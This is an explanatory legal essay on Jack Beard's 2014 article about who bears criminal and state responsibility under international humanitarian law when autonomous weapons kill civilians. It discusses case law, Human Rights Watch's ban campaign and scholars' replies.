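# Jack Beard's "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities": who answers in international law when a weapon chooses its own targets

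## What does Beard's article ask, and what law does it rest on?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. In "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities", published in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, Beard (2014) asks who is legally responsible when such a weapon unlawfully kills civilians. The question falls mainly under international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the "law of war" or "law of armed conflict", which governs the conduct of armed conflict.

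Before joining the University of Nebraska's law faculty in 2011, Jack M. Beard spent fourteen years as Associate Deputy General Counsel for international affairs at the US Department of Defense, according to his Nebraska Law faculty page, *Jack M. Beard*. He worked there on arms control agreements and on the removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. He had also served as a lawyer in the US Army. He was an assistant professor at Nebraska when the article appeared. His colleague Schaefer (2025) marked his retirement from teaching in December 2025 with a tribute, *Professor Jack Beard*.

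### The debate he joined

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Its report, *Losing Humanity*, argued that the weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's deterrent effect. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

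The United Nations took up the matter the next spring. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called the same weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and recommended that states suspend some work on them through national moratoria, partly because it might prove impossible to devise an adequate system of legal accountability. States debated his report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records this as their first discussion of the issue in an international forum. That November, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

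Military lawyers had meanwhile begun to object to the proposed ban. Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, called it "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). Beard sides with Schmitt on whether existing law forbids the weapons, but he is much closer to Human Rights Watch on whether anyone will be held responsible for what the weapons do.

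Beard argues that prosecutors who look for a guilty individual behind an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack will usually fail to find one, and that the reasons no individual is to blame also make it hard to show that the state broke the law. In his view, the central requirement of the law in this area, above all in the rules that protect civilians, is human judgment, by which he means reasoned evaluation by a person in authority. He adds that in 2014, access to effective human judgment already seemed to be the deciding factor in how militaries restricted their most advanced autonomous weapons.

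If the claims about individuals and states are both right, the law has an accountability gap, where someone suffers unlawful harm and no person or state can be held legally responsible for it.

### The rules an attacker must follow

Beard relies mainly on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL). Their standard modern text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never joined the treaty, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

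Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. On some battlefields this only requires recognizing which is which, but a person's protection can also change. A civilian loses it while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier gains it by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. Heyns doubted that sensors and software could handle such changes, especially in insurgencies, where fighters may be identifiable only by their conduct. He gave the example of a civilian holding a large piece of metal, whom the weapon would have to tell apart from a combatant in plain clothes. He also acknowledged an argument in favor of autonomous weapons. A frightened soldier who cannot tell who is approaching may shoot at once, while a robot has no life to protect and could hold its fire until someone shot at it.

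Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike may be lawful even if it kills many civilians whose deaths nobody could have foreseen, and unlawful even if it kills nobody. The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage, and a target's value changes during the conflict. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided in good faith. Heyns left open whether a programmer could ever translate that standard into code.

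Those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to apply to a weapon that picks its target after its operators have turned their attention elsewhere.

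Article 36 of the Protocol (from which the campaign group quoted above takes its name) also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. Reviewers can test what a rifle or a bomb does and compare the results with the rules. An autonomous weapon is harder to review because its behavior depends partly on surroundings that the testers did not choose. Heyns distinguished automatic machines, which work in structured and predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which can operate in open and changing settings and whose actions may therefore be unpredictable.

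Breaches of these rules fall under two separate bodies of law, criminal law for individuals and the law of state responsibility for states. A criminal court can convict a soldier or commander of a war crime only on proof of the required state of mind (mens rea). It can also hold a superior responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes (command responsibility). The law of state responsibility applies when conduct that counts as the state's own breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the breach and make reparation. This body of law imposes no prison sentences and generally requires no proof of a guilty mind.

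Many lawyers would therefore expect a state to remain responsible even where every prosecution fails. For this reason, Beard's claim about states is the less obvious of his two claims about responsibility and needs the more careful defence.

### The continuum of autonomy

Beard places autonomous weapons on a continuum along which human involvement in an attack gradually decreases, rather than treating them as a new kind of weapon (pp. 622–634). Weapons covering most of this range were in service well before 2014.

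Fire-and-forget missiles come near the beginning. As Schmitt describes them, the pilot identifies a target, and the missile locks on and completes the attack without human help. By identifying the target, the pilot has made the choice that matters in law.

The next step is defensive systems that react to threats faster than people can. Phalanx, a gun that protects warships, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its crew can program it in advance with features that mark an object as a threat, such as speed and altitude, so nobody selects the particular missile it shoots down. Beard also discusses the SGR-1, a sentry robot that Samsung Techwin made for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. Heyns reported that it finds targets with infrared sensors and that people operated it at the time, but that it had an "automatic mode". Both systems guard a fixed position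 or a ship, but the SGR-1 raises harder questions because it detects people.

At the far end of the continuum, Beard puts "autonomous combatant systems", machines that would move through a battlespace and find and attack enemies there. These were still a prospect in 2014. The nearest things on Heyns's list were two prototypes: the British Taranis drone, which could search for and locate enemies but needed authorization from mission command to attack, and the American X-47B, which the US Navy had commissioned to demonstrate take-off and landing on aircraft carriers. Heyns expected the pressure toward greater autonomy to persist, because autonomous systems react faster than people and can keep operating when an enemy cuts their communications.

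Israel's Harpy, which is on the same list, shows how hard it is to say where autonomy begins. It searches for radar emitters and destroys those it finds. Heyns called it an autonomous "fire-and-forget" weapon. Schmitt, however, counts a weapon as merely semi-autonomous if a human operator has selected the specific target or the category of target, and "enemy radars" is arguably a category. Heyns and Schmitt, writing in the same year, could thus classify the Harpy differently. Treating autonomy as a continuum handles such cases better than drawing a line, but it leaves open how much autonomy should raise legal concern.

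### In, on and out of the loop

The continuum is usually divided by a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch used this division in *Losing Humanity*, and Schmitt matches its categories with the Pentagon's terms.

| Label | Pentagon term | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or category of target | Fire-and-forget missile |
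| Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Watches and can override | Patriot air defence |
| Human out of the loop | Fully autonomous | Programs and activates the weapon | None in US service in 2013 |

Beard distrusts the labels, especially the middle one, because they record that a person has a place in the process without showing whether that person can do anything useful there. His example is the Centurion, a land version of Phalanx that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The account comes from Singer (2010), who reported in *War of the Machines* that the operator in practice has only a veto, must use it within half a second, and will seldom want to challenge what looks like the machine's better judgment. A person can press a button in half a second but can't check whether the object on the screen is really a mortar round.

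The Centurion is a limited example because it fires at munitions in flight. A bad decision endangers far fewer civilians than it would in a weapon that targets people, so a commander may sensibly accept a nominal veto. Beard's point still holds, because the label "on the loop" would apply equally to the Centurion's operator and to a supervisor with ten minutes and a clear video feed. Heyns had similarly noted that a supervisor may lack both access to the information behind a robot's decision and the time to consider it, and concluded that people are then in effect out of the loop.

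A second example, often cited for the same point, is weaker. Crews can override the US Navy's Aegis air defence system in all four of its modes, but according to Brookings' *In the Loop* this power often matters little. It cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. But officers on the Vincennes ordered the missile launch themselves, and the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported a descent. The disaster shows that people in the loop can fail badly under pressure, but it is poor evidence that the machine had displaced them.

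### Are such weapons unlawful in themselves?

Beard rejects Human Rights Watch's earlier argument that fully autonomous weapons appeared incapable of obeying the main rules of international humanitarian law (pages 634 to 641). If no such weapon could obey those rules, fielding one would already be unlawful, and there would be little need to ask who is responsible for a particular attack.

The answer depends on the distinction between an unlawful weapon and the unlawful use of a lawful one. In Schmitt's example, a rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can commit a crime with it by shooting a civilian. The law forbids biological weapons, however, even against enemy troops. Schmitt complained that Human Rights Watch had conflated whether a weapon is lawful with whether its use is.

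International law can forbid a weapon in a few ways. A treaty may ban it by name, though as of 2014 no treaty had done so for autonomous weapons. A rule dating from the Hague Convention of 1899 also prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The rule protects combatants from suffering that serves no military purpose, and it concerns a weapon's effects on the body. Autonomy changes how a target is chosen, but a bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer aimed it. The rule would therefore prohibit an autonomous weapon only if its ammunition were already unlawful.

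The more serious candidate for a rule against autonomous weapons is the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be contained. An autonomous weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians would be unlawful in a city. But to rule out all autonomous weapons, one would have to show that none could comply anywhere, which is very hard. Heyns, a critic of these weapons, conceded that one set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply. This concession seems enough to defeat the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful as such, but it doesn't show that any particular model is lawful where an army would want to use it.

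That leaves the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague conference of 1899. In its modern form, it provides that in cases treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch thought that autonomous weapons might violate it. Beard holds that the clause is not an independent ground for a ban. On this view, it guards against inferring that whatever treaties do not forbid is allowed, but widespread revulsion at a weapon does not make the weapon illegal until states turn that revulsion into a treaty or custom.

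In a footnote, Beard cites the contrary reading, that humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right and a weapon could fail them while breaking no other rule. The clause's wording gives this some support, since it lists them alongside custom. The International Court of Justice had its best chance to settle the point in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It invoked the clause to affirm that existing principles and rules of humanitarian law apply to those weapons, but did not derive a separate prohibition from it. This fits Beard's reading better, although the Court never ruled out the other.

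## Who can be punished when an autonomous weapon kills civilians?

In Part IV of the article (pp. 642–663), Beard considers whom a prosecutor might charge after an unlawful attack and argues that in most cases some element of the crime will be missing. In a hypothetical case, an officer launches an armed drone to search a fixed area of farmland for truck-mounted rocket launchers. The drone has passed its legal review and needs no human approval to fire. On a road inside the area, it classifies a bus with pipes strapped to the roof as a launcher and destroys it, killing thirty passengers.

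A war crime requires both a forbidden act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind. Nobody involved wanted to hit a bus, so the main difficulty is establishing mens rea.

The weapon itself is easy to rule out as a defendant. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives the standard reasons: a machine has no intentions, international courts try only human beings, and punishment would neither deter a machine nor mean anything to it.

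### The makers

The international criminal courts also cannot try the company that built the drone, because their statutes cover only "natural persons". A prosecutor could still charge its engineers or executives as individuals, most plausibly with aiding and abetting. At the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which produced most of the modern case law, the helper had to know that their actions would assist a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a stricter standard, under which the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

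Courts have convicted suppliers on this basis before. In the Zyklon B case of 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had sold the pesticide to Auschwitz. They argued that they had supplied it for disinfection, so the case depended on what they knew. The court found that the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy knew the SS was using the gas to kill people, and sentenced both to death. It acquitted the firm's technician. The drone's makers, by contrast, know their product will kill, but killing the crew of an enemy rocket launcher is lawful, and they neither knew nor intended that the drone would attack a bus.

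The unpredictability that complicates legal reviews also makes knowledge harder to prove. So does the number of people who work on the software, since each may understand only part of it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks critics overstate this "many hands" problem. He argues that the system's logs may record who gave it which instructions, and that the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them knew of the danger. He imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it confuses their uniforms with military ones. The officer who activated it did not know it could make that mistake, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

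That example doesn't quite work because aiding and abetting depends on someone else's crime, and an officer who knew nothing has not committed one. Heller relies on the same logic when he discusses commanders. A prosecutor would have to treat the programmer as a principal who used the officer as an innocent instrument, and then prove that the programmer had a guilty mind. A programmer who keeps quiet about a known weakness is blameworthy, but usually does not intend to kill policemen.

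Victims might sue the manufacturer instead, since civil liability can rest on negligence. Human Rights Watch examined such suits in the United States, a country friendly to litigation, and found them mostly barred. Contractors are immune from claims arising from wartime acts, and from claims over weapons they built to government specifications without deliberately misleading the military. Even without those immunities, a plaintiff would have to show that the software was defective, which the destruction of a bus does not prove.

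### The officer who launched the drone

The officer chose the search area, the type of target and the time of launch, which makes the officer a more natural defendant than anyone at the factory. Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians "wilfully" and causing death or serious injury is a grave breach, and so a war crime. The leading interpretation of that word comes from the ICTY's trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment, the trial chamber held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless person accepts the possibility of harm without being certain of it, while a negligent person fails to think of it or to take enough care.

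In the bus case, the officer had good test results and no reports of trouble. A more careful officer might have asked how the drone handled vehicles with loads on the roof, but failing to ask is negligence at most, so the mental element is missing. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack fails for a similar reason. That grave breach requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and the officer expected to hit a rocket launcher.

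The result could be different if, a week earlier, the same drone had fired on a truck carrying pipes, and the officer had read the incident report and then launched it again over a road with a regular bus service. A prosecutor could then argue that the officer accepted the possibility of another such attack. Heller makes the same point about what he calls "predictable unpredictability", arguing that an operator who keeps using a weapon that has already behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. Beard's argument is therefore strongest the first time a weapon fails in a particular way, and weakens with each failure that the military records and passes on.

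Some lawyers also see a problem with the forbidden act. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites Paola Gaeta's doubt about whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as its user's act. For a drone searching a fixed area, this seems a weaker obstacle than the mental element, because the officer did start an attack, even though the drone picked the vehicle.

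### The commander

A prosecutor could charge the officer's superior, a colonel, in two ways. If the colonel ordered the mission, the prosecutor could charge them with ordering a crime. The ICTY settled the level of risk this charge requires in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The trial chamber had held that knowing of a risk of crimes and accepting it was enough. In 2004 the Appeals Chamber ruled that this standard was too low and required awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would be committed in carrying out the order. It overturned most of Blaškić's convictions and cut his sentence from 45 years to nine.

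This threshold is hard to apply to a weapon with a known error rate. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle on one mission in a thousand. A colonel who orders a single mission runs a risk of 0.1 percent, too low to count as substantial. Over a thousand missions, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Blaškić concerned what a commander foresaw when giving an order, so applying it tends to excuse each order separately, even when the generals who approved the whole program could expect a civilian vehicle to be hit eventually. Even when such an attack is foreseeable, it is a crime only if someone has the required guilty mind.

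The other approach is command responsibility, but Beard objects that this requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. The drone cannot commit a crime because it has no state of mind, and the officer was at most negligent, so there was no crime for the colonel to prevent.

Jens Ohlin, a specialist in international criminal law, has tried to get around this with a proposal that draws on the Nuremberg trials. Dickinson (2018) describes it in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Senior Nazis killed through a bureaucracy, and Ohlin argues that their control of it made them responsible, whatever the state of mind of the officials inside it. An autonomous weapon could count as a similar apparatus. Dickinson doubts that "effective control" carries over easily to complex systems that their operators may misunderstand, and she notes that Ohlin himself still requires at least recklessness. Under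 his theory, a general who fields a drone despite repeated warnings might be held responsible, but the theory would not help much with a first failure.

Even if a court treated the drone as a subordinate capable of crime, it would still have to find that the colonel knew or "had reason to know" what the drone was about to do. The ICTY Appeals Chamber interpreted that phrase in 2001 in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees. It held that a superior has reason to know only if available information would have put the superior on notice of the crimes. The information need not prove the crimes, but it must be alarming enough to call for further inquiry. A commander without such information is not guilty merely for failing to look for it.

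Human Rights Watch asks what counts as notice when the subordinate is a machine. If one drone misidentifies a truck, are commanders on notice about that drone only, or about every drone running the same software? Does a failure to recognize civilians also warn of bad proportionality decisions? It seems fairly clear that notice extends to every drone with the same software, since identical code is likely to repeat a mistake in similar conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what another soldier will do. Autonomous weapons could therefore make commanders easier to convict on this point, provided they receive the incident reports.

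The colonel must also have had the material ability to prevent or punish the crime and have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to do so. Punishing the drone is pointless, and stopping it may be impossible if it has lost its radio link or fires within seconds of finding a target. A court could still blame the colonel for sending out a drone that nobody could recall, but only if the colonel already had reason to expect a crime.

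### The lower standard in the Rome Statute

Beard's account of what a commander must know rests on the ICTY cases. He leaves the wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute to a footnote, though it deserved more space. Article 28 makes a military commander liable if he or she "should have known" that forces under his or her command were committing or about to commit crimes. Heller reads the phrase as a negligence standard, as did an ICC pre-trial chamber in the 2009 case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba. The chamber added that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing. A colonel who never asked for the incident reports might escape liability under Čelebići but be guilty under Article 28.

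It doesn't rescue the bus prosecution, though, because Article 28 lowers the standard only for the commander. Someone under the colonel's command must still have committed a crime, and the ICC is stricter than the ICTY about that person's state of mind. Its statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and Bo notes that the court has required direct intent for attacks on civilians. Suppose the officer was reckless, having read about the truck and launched anyway. Under Galić that could be a war crime. At the ICC it probably would not be, and the colonel's negligence would then have no crime to attach to. Article 28 makes a practical difference when a subordinate misuses the weapon on purpose, for example by setting it to attack buses, and a careless superior fails to notice. Beard's conclusion survives for accidents, but his footnote hides a real route to convicting commanders in cases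 of deliberate misuse. (The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the Statute, which further limits its reach.)

Joint criminal enterprise does not provide a basis for conviction either. The ICTY used this doctrine to convict members of a group for crimes they planned together. Its widest form also covers crimes outside the plan if they were foreseeable and the defendant willingly took that risk. But the group must have had a criminal plan, and the plan here, to destroy rocket launchers, was not criminal.

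### Discipline without prosecution

Human Rights Watch treats these obstacles as another reason for the ban it had sought since 2012. It argues that only personal punishment, not compensation, deters future crimes and gives victims retribution. Dickinson agrees with much of this analysis but thinks the debate has overlooked what armed forces do when no crime has occurred. Their internal inquiries can lead to reprimands, demotions, dismissals or changes in procedure, none of which requires proof of intent. She finds a legal basis for these measures in the Fourth Geneva Convention, which obliges states to suppress all breaches, not only grave ones, and in Additional Protocol I, which refers to "disciplinary or penal action".

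Her main example involves no autonomous weapon. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off early, without the list of protected sites. The aircraft's video feed failed, and enemy fire disrupted the alignment of its targeting system. Troops on the ground confirmed the target although they could not see it. Senior officers had both the list and the building's coordinates but did not notice that they matched. Hospital staff called the US military during the attack, but it did not stop at once.

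CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, released the investigation the following April. It found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but none had committed a war crime. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties ranging from removal from command to retraining. General Joseph Votel said no one faced criminal charges because the lack of intent "takes it out of the realm of being considered a war crime" (*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike*, 2016).

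That statement of the law is too simple. If "wilfully" includes recklessness, as the Galić judgment held, the military had to establish more than that nobody meant to hit a hospital. It also had to ask whether anyone had recognized a serious chance that the building was protected and gone ahead anyway. A court might well have answered no, but no court examined the question. The people who did belonged to the organization under investigation. The commander of US forces in Afghanistan appointed the investigating officer and approved the report. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) pointed out that Votel himself had headed US Special Operations Command at the time of the raid.

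Dickinson concedes that such procedures leave much to the discretion of the officers in charge and can lack independence and openness. She also cites the military justice expert Eugene Fidell, who thought the Pentagon should have convened a court of inquiry, much of which could have been open to the public.

Discipline has a further limit when the weapon is autonomous. Investigators at Kunduz could point to people who had failed to check a list or had confirmed a target they couldn't see. Those investigating the bus might find that the officer followed every procedure and that the drone stayed within the error rate its reviewers had accepted. They could ground the drone and demand better tests, but they would have nobody to reprimand. Dickinson's other example is closer to this. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defense battery misidentified a British aircraft as a missile,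 its operator accepted the identification, and the battery shot the aircraft down. The most useful product of the later inquiries was a Defense Science Board report on how to fix the system. Such a report probably does more to prevent the next accident than a trial would, but it doesn't provide the personal accountability that Human Rights Watch wants for victims.

### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

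Kunduz also supports a more basic objection to the whole argument. Heller, who was a special adviser to the ICC prosecutor when he wrote, accepts that no one is criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon makes an error that nobody intended or foresaw, but he replies that the same is true of human soldiers. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank and fires on it has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, and the soldier's commander is not responsible either. Heller argues that the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap armies already tolerate. He expects that machines will in time make fewer such errors than frightened and tired people do.

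He is right about the law, and this considerably weakens Beard's argument if it is read as a case against the weapons. Still, the two situations differ in what a court can investigate. When a soldier claims to have mistaken an ambulance for a tank, a prosecutor can question the soldier, reconstruct the view from the gun and persuade the judges that the claim is a lie. With the drone, nobody held any belief about the bus. A court could examine only the officer's decision to launch, made before the bus came into view. Logs would show what the drone's sensors detected, but they can't prove a guilty mind if nobody had one. So autonomous weapons may replace some deliberate or reckless killings that a court could punish with accidents that it can't. That may still be better if far fewer people die.

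Bo's reply focuses on how hard it is to establish whether fewer people would die. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and tests of a system may not predict how it will perform in a new war. Bo also rejects comparing people with machines, because armies mostly use them together. In Gaza, according to the reporting Bo cites, Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system had marked, mainly to confirm that the person was male. An error in that process can't be attributed solely to the software or to the person who approved the strike.

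Bo does not dispute that the law already lets most mistakes in war go unpunished, but objects to treating this as inevitable. Bo expects the law to rely less on direct intent and more on foreseeable risk, and to punish people for failing to supervise a system as well as for using it to attack. Courts could also make the opposite mistake and punish someone who had only limited control over the weapon. After some accidents involving automated aircraft, investigators blamed the pilot even though the machine had much of the control, and a war crimes court might likewise blame the nearest operator. As of Bo's reply in May 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

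A standard based on risk would make only a limited difference in the bus case. An officer who knows about the truck and launches anyway is arguably already guilty under the Galić reading of "wilfully", so the new standard would matter most at the ICC. An officer who had no warning would still be innocent unless states made negligence a war crime. Rebecca Crootof, whose "war torts" proposal would make states pay for such harm, opposes that step.

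## Is the state responsible when no person can be blamed?

Beard argues that the problems that defeat individual prosecutions also hinder efforts to hold states responsible (pp. 663–678). A state meets its duties under IHL through the decisions of its commanders. If nobody who handled the drone made an unlawful decision, it is hard to say what the state did wrong when the drone destroyed the bus.

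The main statement of the law is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. They are not a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them as a guide to customary law. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

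Beard's reasoning concerns only breach. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, lists him among the writers who accept that states can be held to account for what their autonomous weapons do, and remarks that they often did not fully examine how attribution works. Separating breach from attribution matters because "haunt" suggests trouble with the whole of state responsibility, but attribution is fairly simple.

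### Whose act was it?

Under Article 4 of the 2001 Articles, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. This holds even if a soldier exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The wording goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, as Albader (2023) notes in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*.

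Neither rule depends on whether a person or a machine chose the target, but both require a human act. Article 91 refers to "persons", and according to the Commission's commentary, a state acts only when some person or group acts or fails to act. The drone's launch meets this requirement because the officer did it as part of the job.

The conduct of an army's fully autonomous weapon can be attributed to the state even without the state's direct and effective control, although a few scholars have argued that such control is required. The control test comes from Article 8, which covers people outside the state's own organs, as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of the test in the Nicaragua case, where even financing and equipping rebels and selecting their targets did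 not make a state responsible for the rebels' conduct. An army's own drones fall under Article 4 instead, which covers state organs, including the army. Malik and colleagues are writing about cyber weapons, but their reading of Article 4 also applies to armed drones.

### Villagers at the perimeter

Pacholska's main claim is that military AI raises no unique issue under the law of state responsibility. She tests it on an imaginary case in which a country, Alpha, is fighting an armed group, Beta, on foreign soil. Alpha guards its base near the front with a defence system that can fire at people as well as incoming munitions. The system treats people as threats if they are armed, are inside a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as avoiding roads or ignoring warnings.

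One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. The villagers flee across the fields in the dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and the system flags them as a possible target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming. Pacholska gives two versions of what happens next. In the first, the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorizes the system to fire. In the second, the system is fully autonomous and fires without human confirmation.

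In the version with sentries, she concludes that Alpha broke no rule if it could not feasibly have taken any other precaution. Whether the wrong information came from a computer or a sentry makes no legal difference. In the fully autonomous version, Alpha did not do everything feasible to verify the target, so it breached both the duty to take precautions and the rule of distinction. The wrongful conduct was the commander's decision to use such a weapon at all, which counts as Alpha's own conduct.

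The villagers die in both versions, but Alpha is responsible in only one because the rule concerns the attacker's conduct. This gives states a reason to add human checks. They could also add a sentry just for legal cover, although it would hardly count as verification if the sentry's glance were too short to reveal anything.

Pacholska's verdict on the fully autonomous version also depends on the sentries having been available. The drone in the bus case is harder to classify because nobody confirmed its target, yet it does not meet her definition of a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. If the drone had a working video link and time to spare, failing to have someone look at the "launcher" was probably a breach. If the enemy had jammed the link, the question would be whether the officer should have launched the drone over a public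 road without a working link.

She also worries that a commander could face military justice if a fully autonomous weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions just like those of its tests. To avoid this, she suggests treating the weapon as an "agent" of the state, so that its conduct would count as the state's without anyone having to find the commander at fault. She presents this as a proposal for future law, and no one has used it yet. It would spare some commanders, but it changes attribution, the step that already works. Judges would still have to decide whether a weapon, which has no beliefs, can make an honest mistake.

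### Does an honest mistake break the law?

Under the Commission's commentary, whether intention matters depends on the rule that a state is accused of breaking. If the rule requires no mental element, only the state's act matters. A state's responsibility for an attack by an autonomous weapon therefore depends largely on whether the rule of distinction forbids every attack on civilians or only those in which the attacker knew, or should have known, that they were civilians.

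The text of Additional Protocol I favors the stricter reading. Its rule that civilians shall not be the object of attack mentions no state of mind, whereas the grave breach of attacking civilians includes the word "wilfully". The drafters evidently added a mental element where they wanted one. Other lawyers reply that "directing" an attack at civilians already implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake would negate.

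Pacholska finds modest support for this second view in practice. Her best authority is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their 1998–2000 war and which had the very rare power to rule on states' violations of IHL. In a 2005 award, it found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed Ethiopian civilian property, but it did not find Eritrea responsible for that damage, because the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". Pacholska also cites official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and a 2017 English High Court ruling on arms sales to Saudi Arabia that described distinction as prohibiting "intentional attacks".

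The 2005 award supports Pacholska's argument less strongly than she suggests. Its examples of unlawful conduct include indiscriminate attacks, which do not require an intention to hit civilians, so Ethiopia could have proved a violation without proving that intention. The passage also did not concern gunners who aimed at a civilian building because they mistook it for a barracks. The English remark was arguably not needed to decide the case. Compensation doesn't settle the point either, because states often pay victims without admitting liability, even after obvious violations. Pacholska's conclusion that reasonable mistakes do not breach distinction is defensible, as she puts it, but no court has firmly established it.

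If she is right, part of Beard's claim still holds. When everyone involved took all feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the state has breached no obligation, and the victims have no claim against it under IHL. But the same is true when human sentries make the mistake, so autonomy did not create this gap.

The claim is wrong for the wide range of cases between a crime and a reasonable mistake. The officer's failure to ask how the drone handled loaded roofs is not enough for a war crime, but it could still mean that the armed forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target. After the Kunduz hospital strike, for example, the US military found violations of IHL but no war crime. Most of the obstacles to a prosecution, above all the need to prove a guilty mind, therefore do not apply to state responsibility.

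A state might also admit that it fell short of its obligations but plead force majeure, an excuse for unforeseen events or irresistible forces beyond its control that make compliance materially impossible. Pacholska observes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a design failure. Albader argues that states should not be allowed this excuse for autonomous weapons. The rule's exceptions support her argument, because a state cannot plead force majeure if it helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. In 1906, for example, French officers at firing practice on a warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay because the officers had been careless. A military that fields a weapon knowing it sometimes behaves unpredictably has arguably assumed the risk that it will.

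### Paying without guilt

Even where a breach occurred, the victims' government would have to prove it, and the attacking state holds the test results, the software and the logs. This practical difficulty is probably the strongest remaining point in Beard's claim about states. It is also one of the reasons Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, wants to change the standard of liability.

Crootof agrees with Beard about prosecutions but rejects making negligence a war crime as the remedy. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either choose defendants for political reasons or bring no cases. She also does not think a crime limited to autonomous weapons could stay limited to them, since it is hard to justify punishing carelessness with a drone but not with an artillery piece that causes the same deaths.

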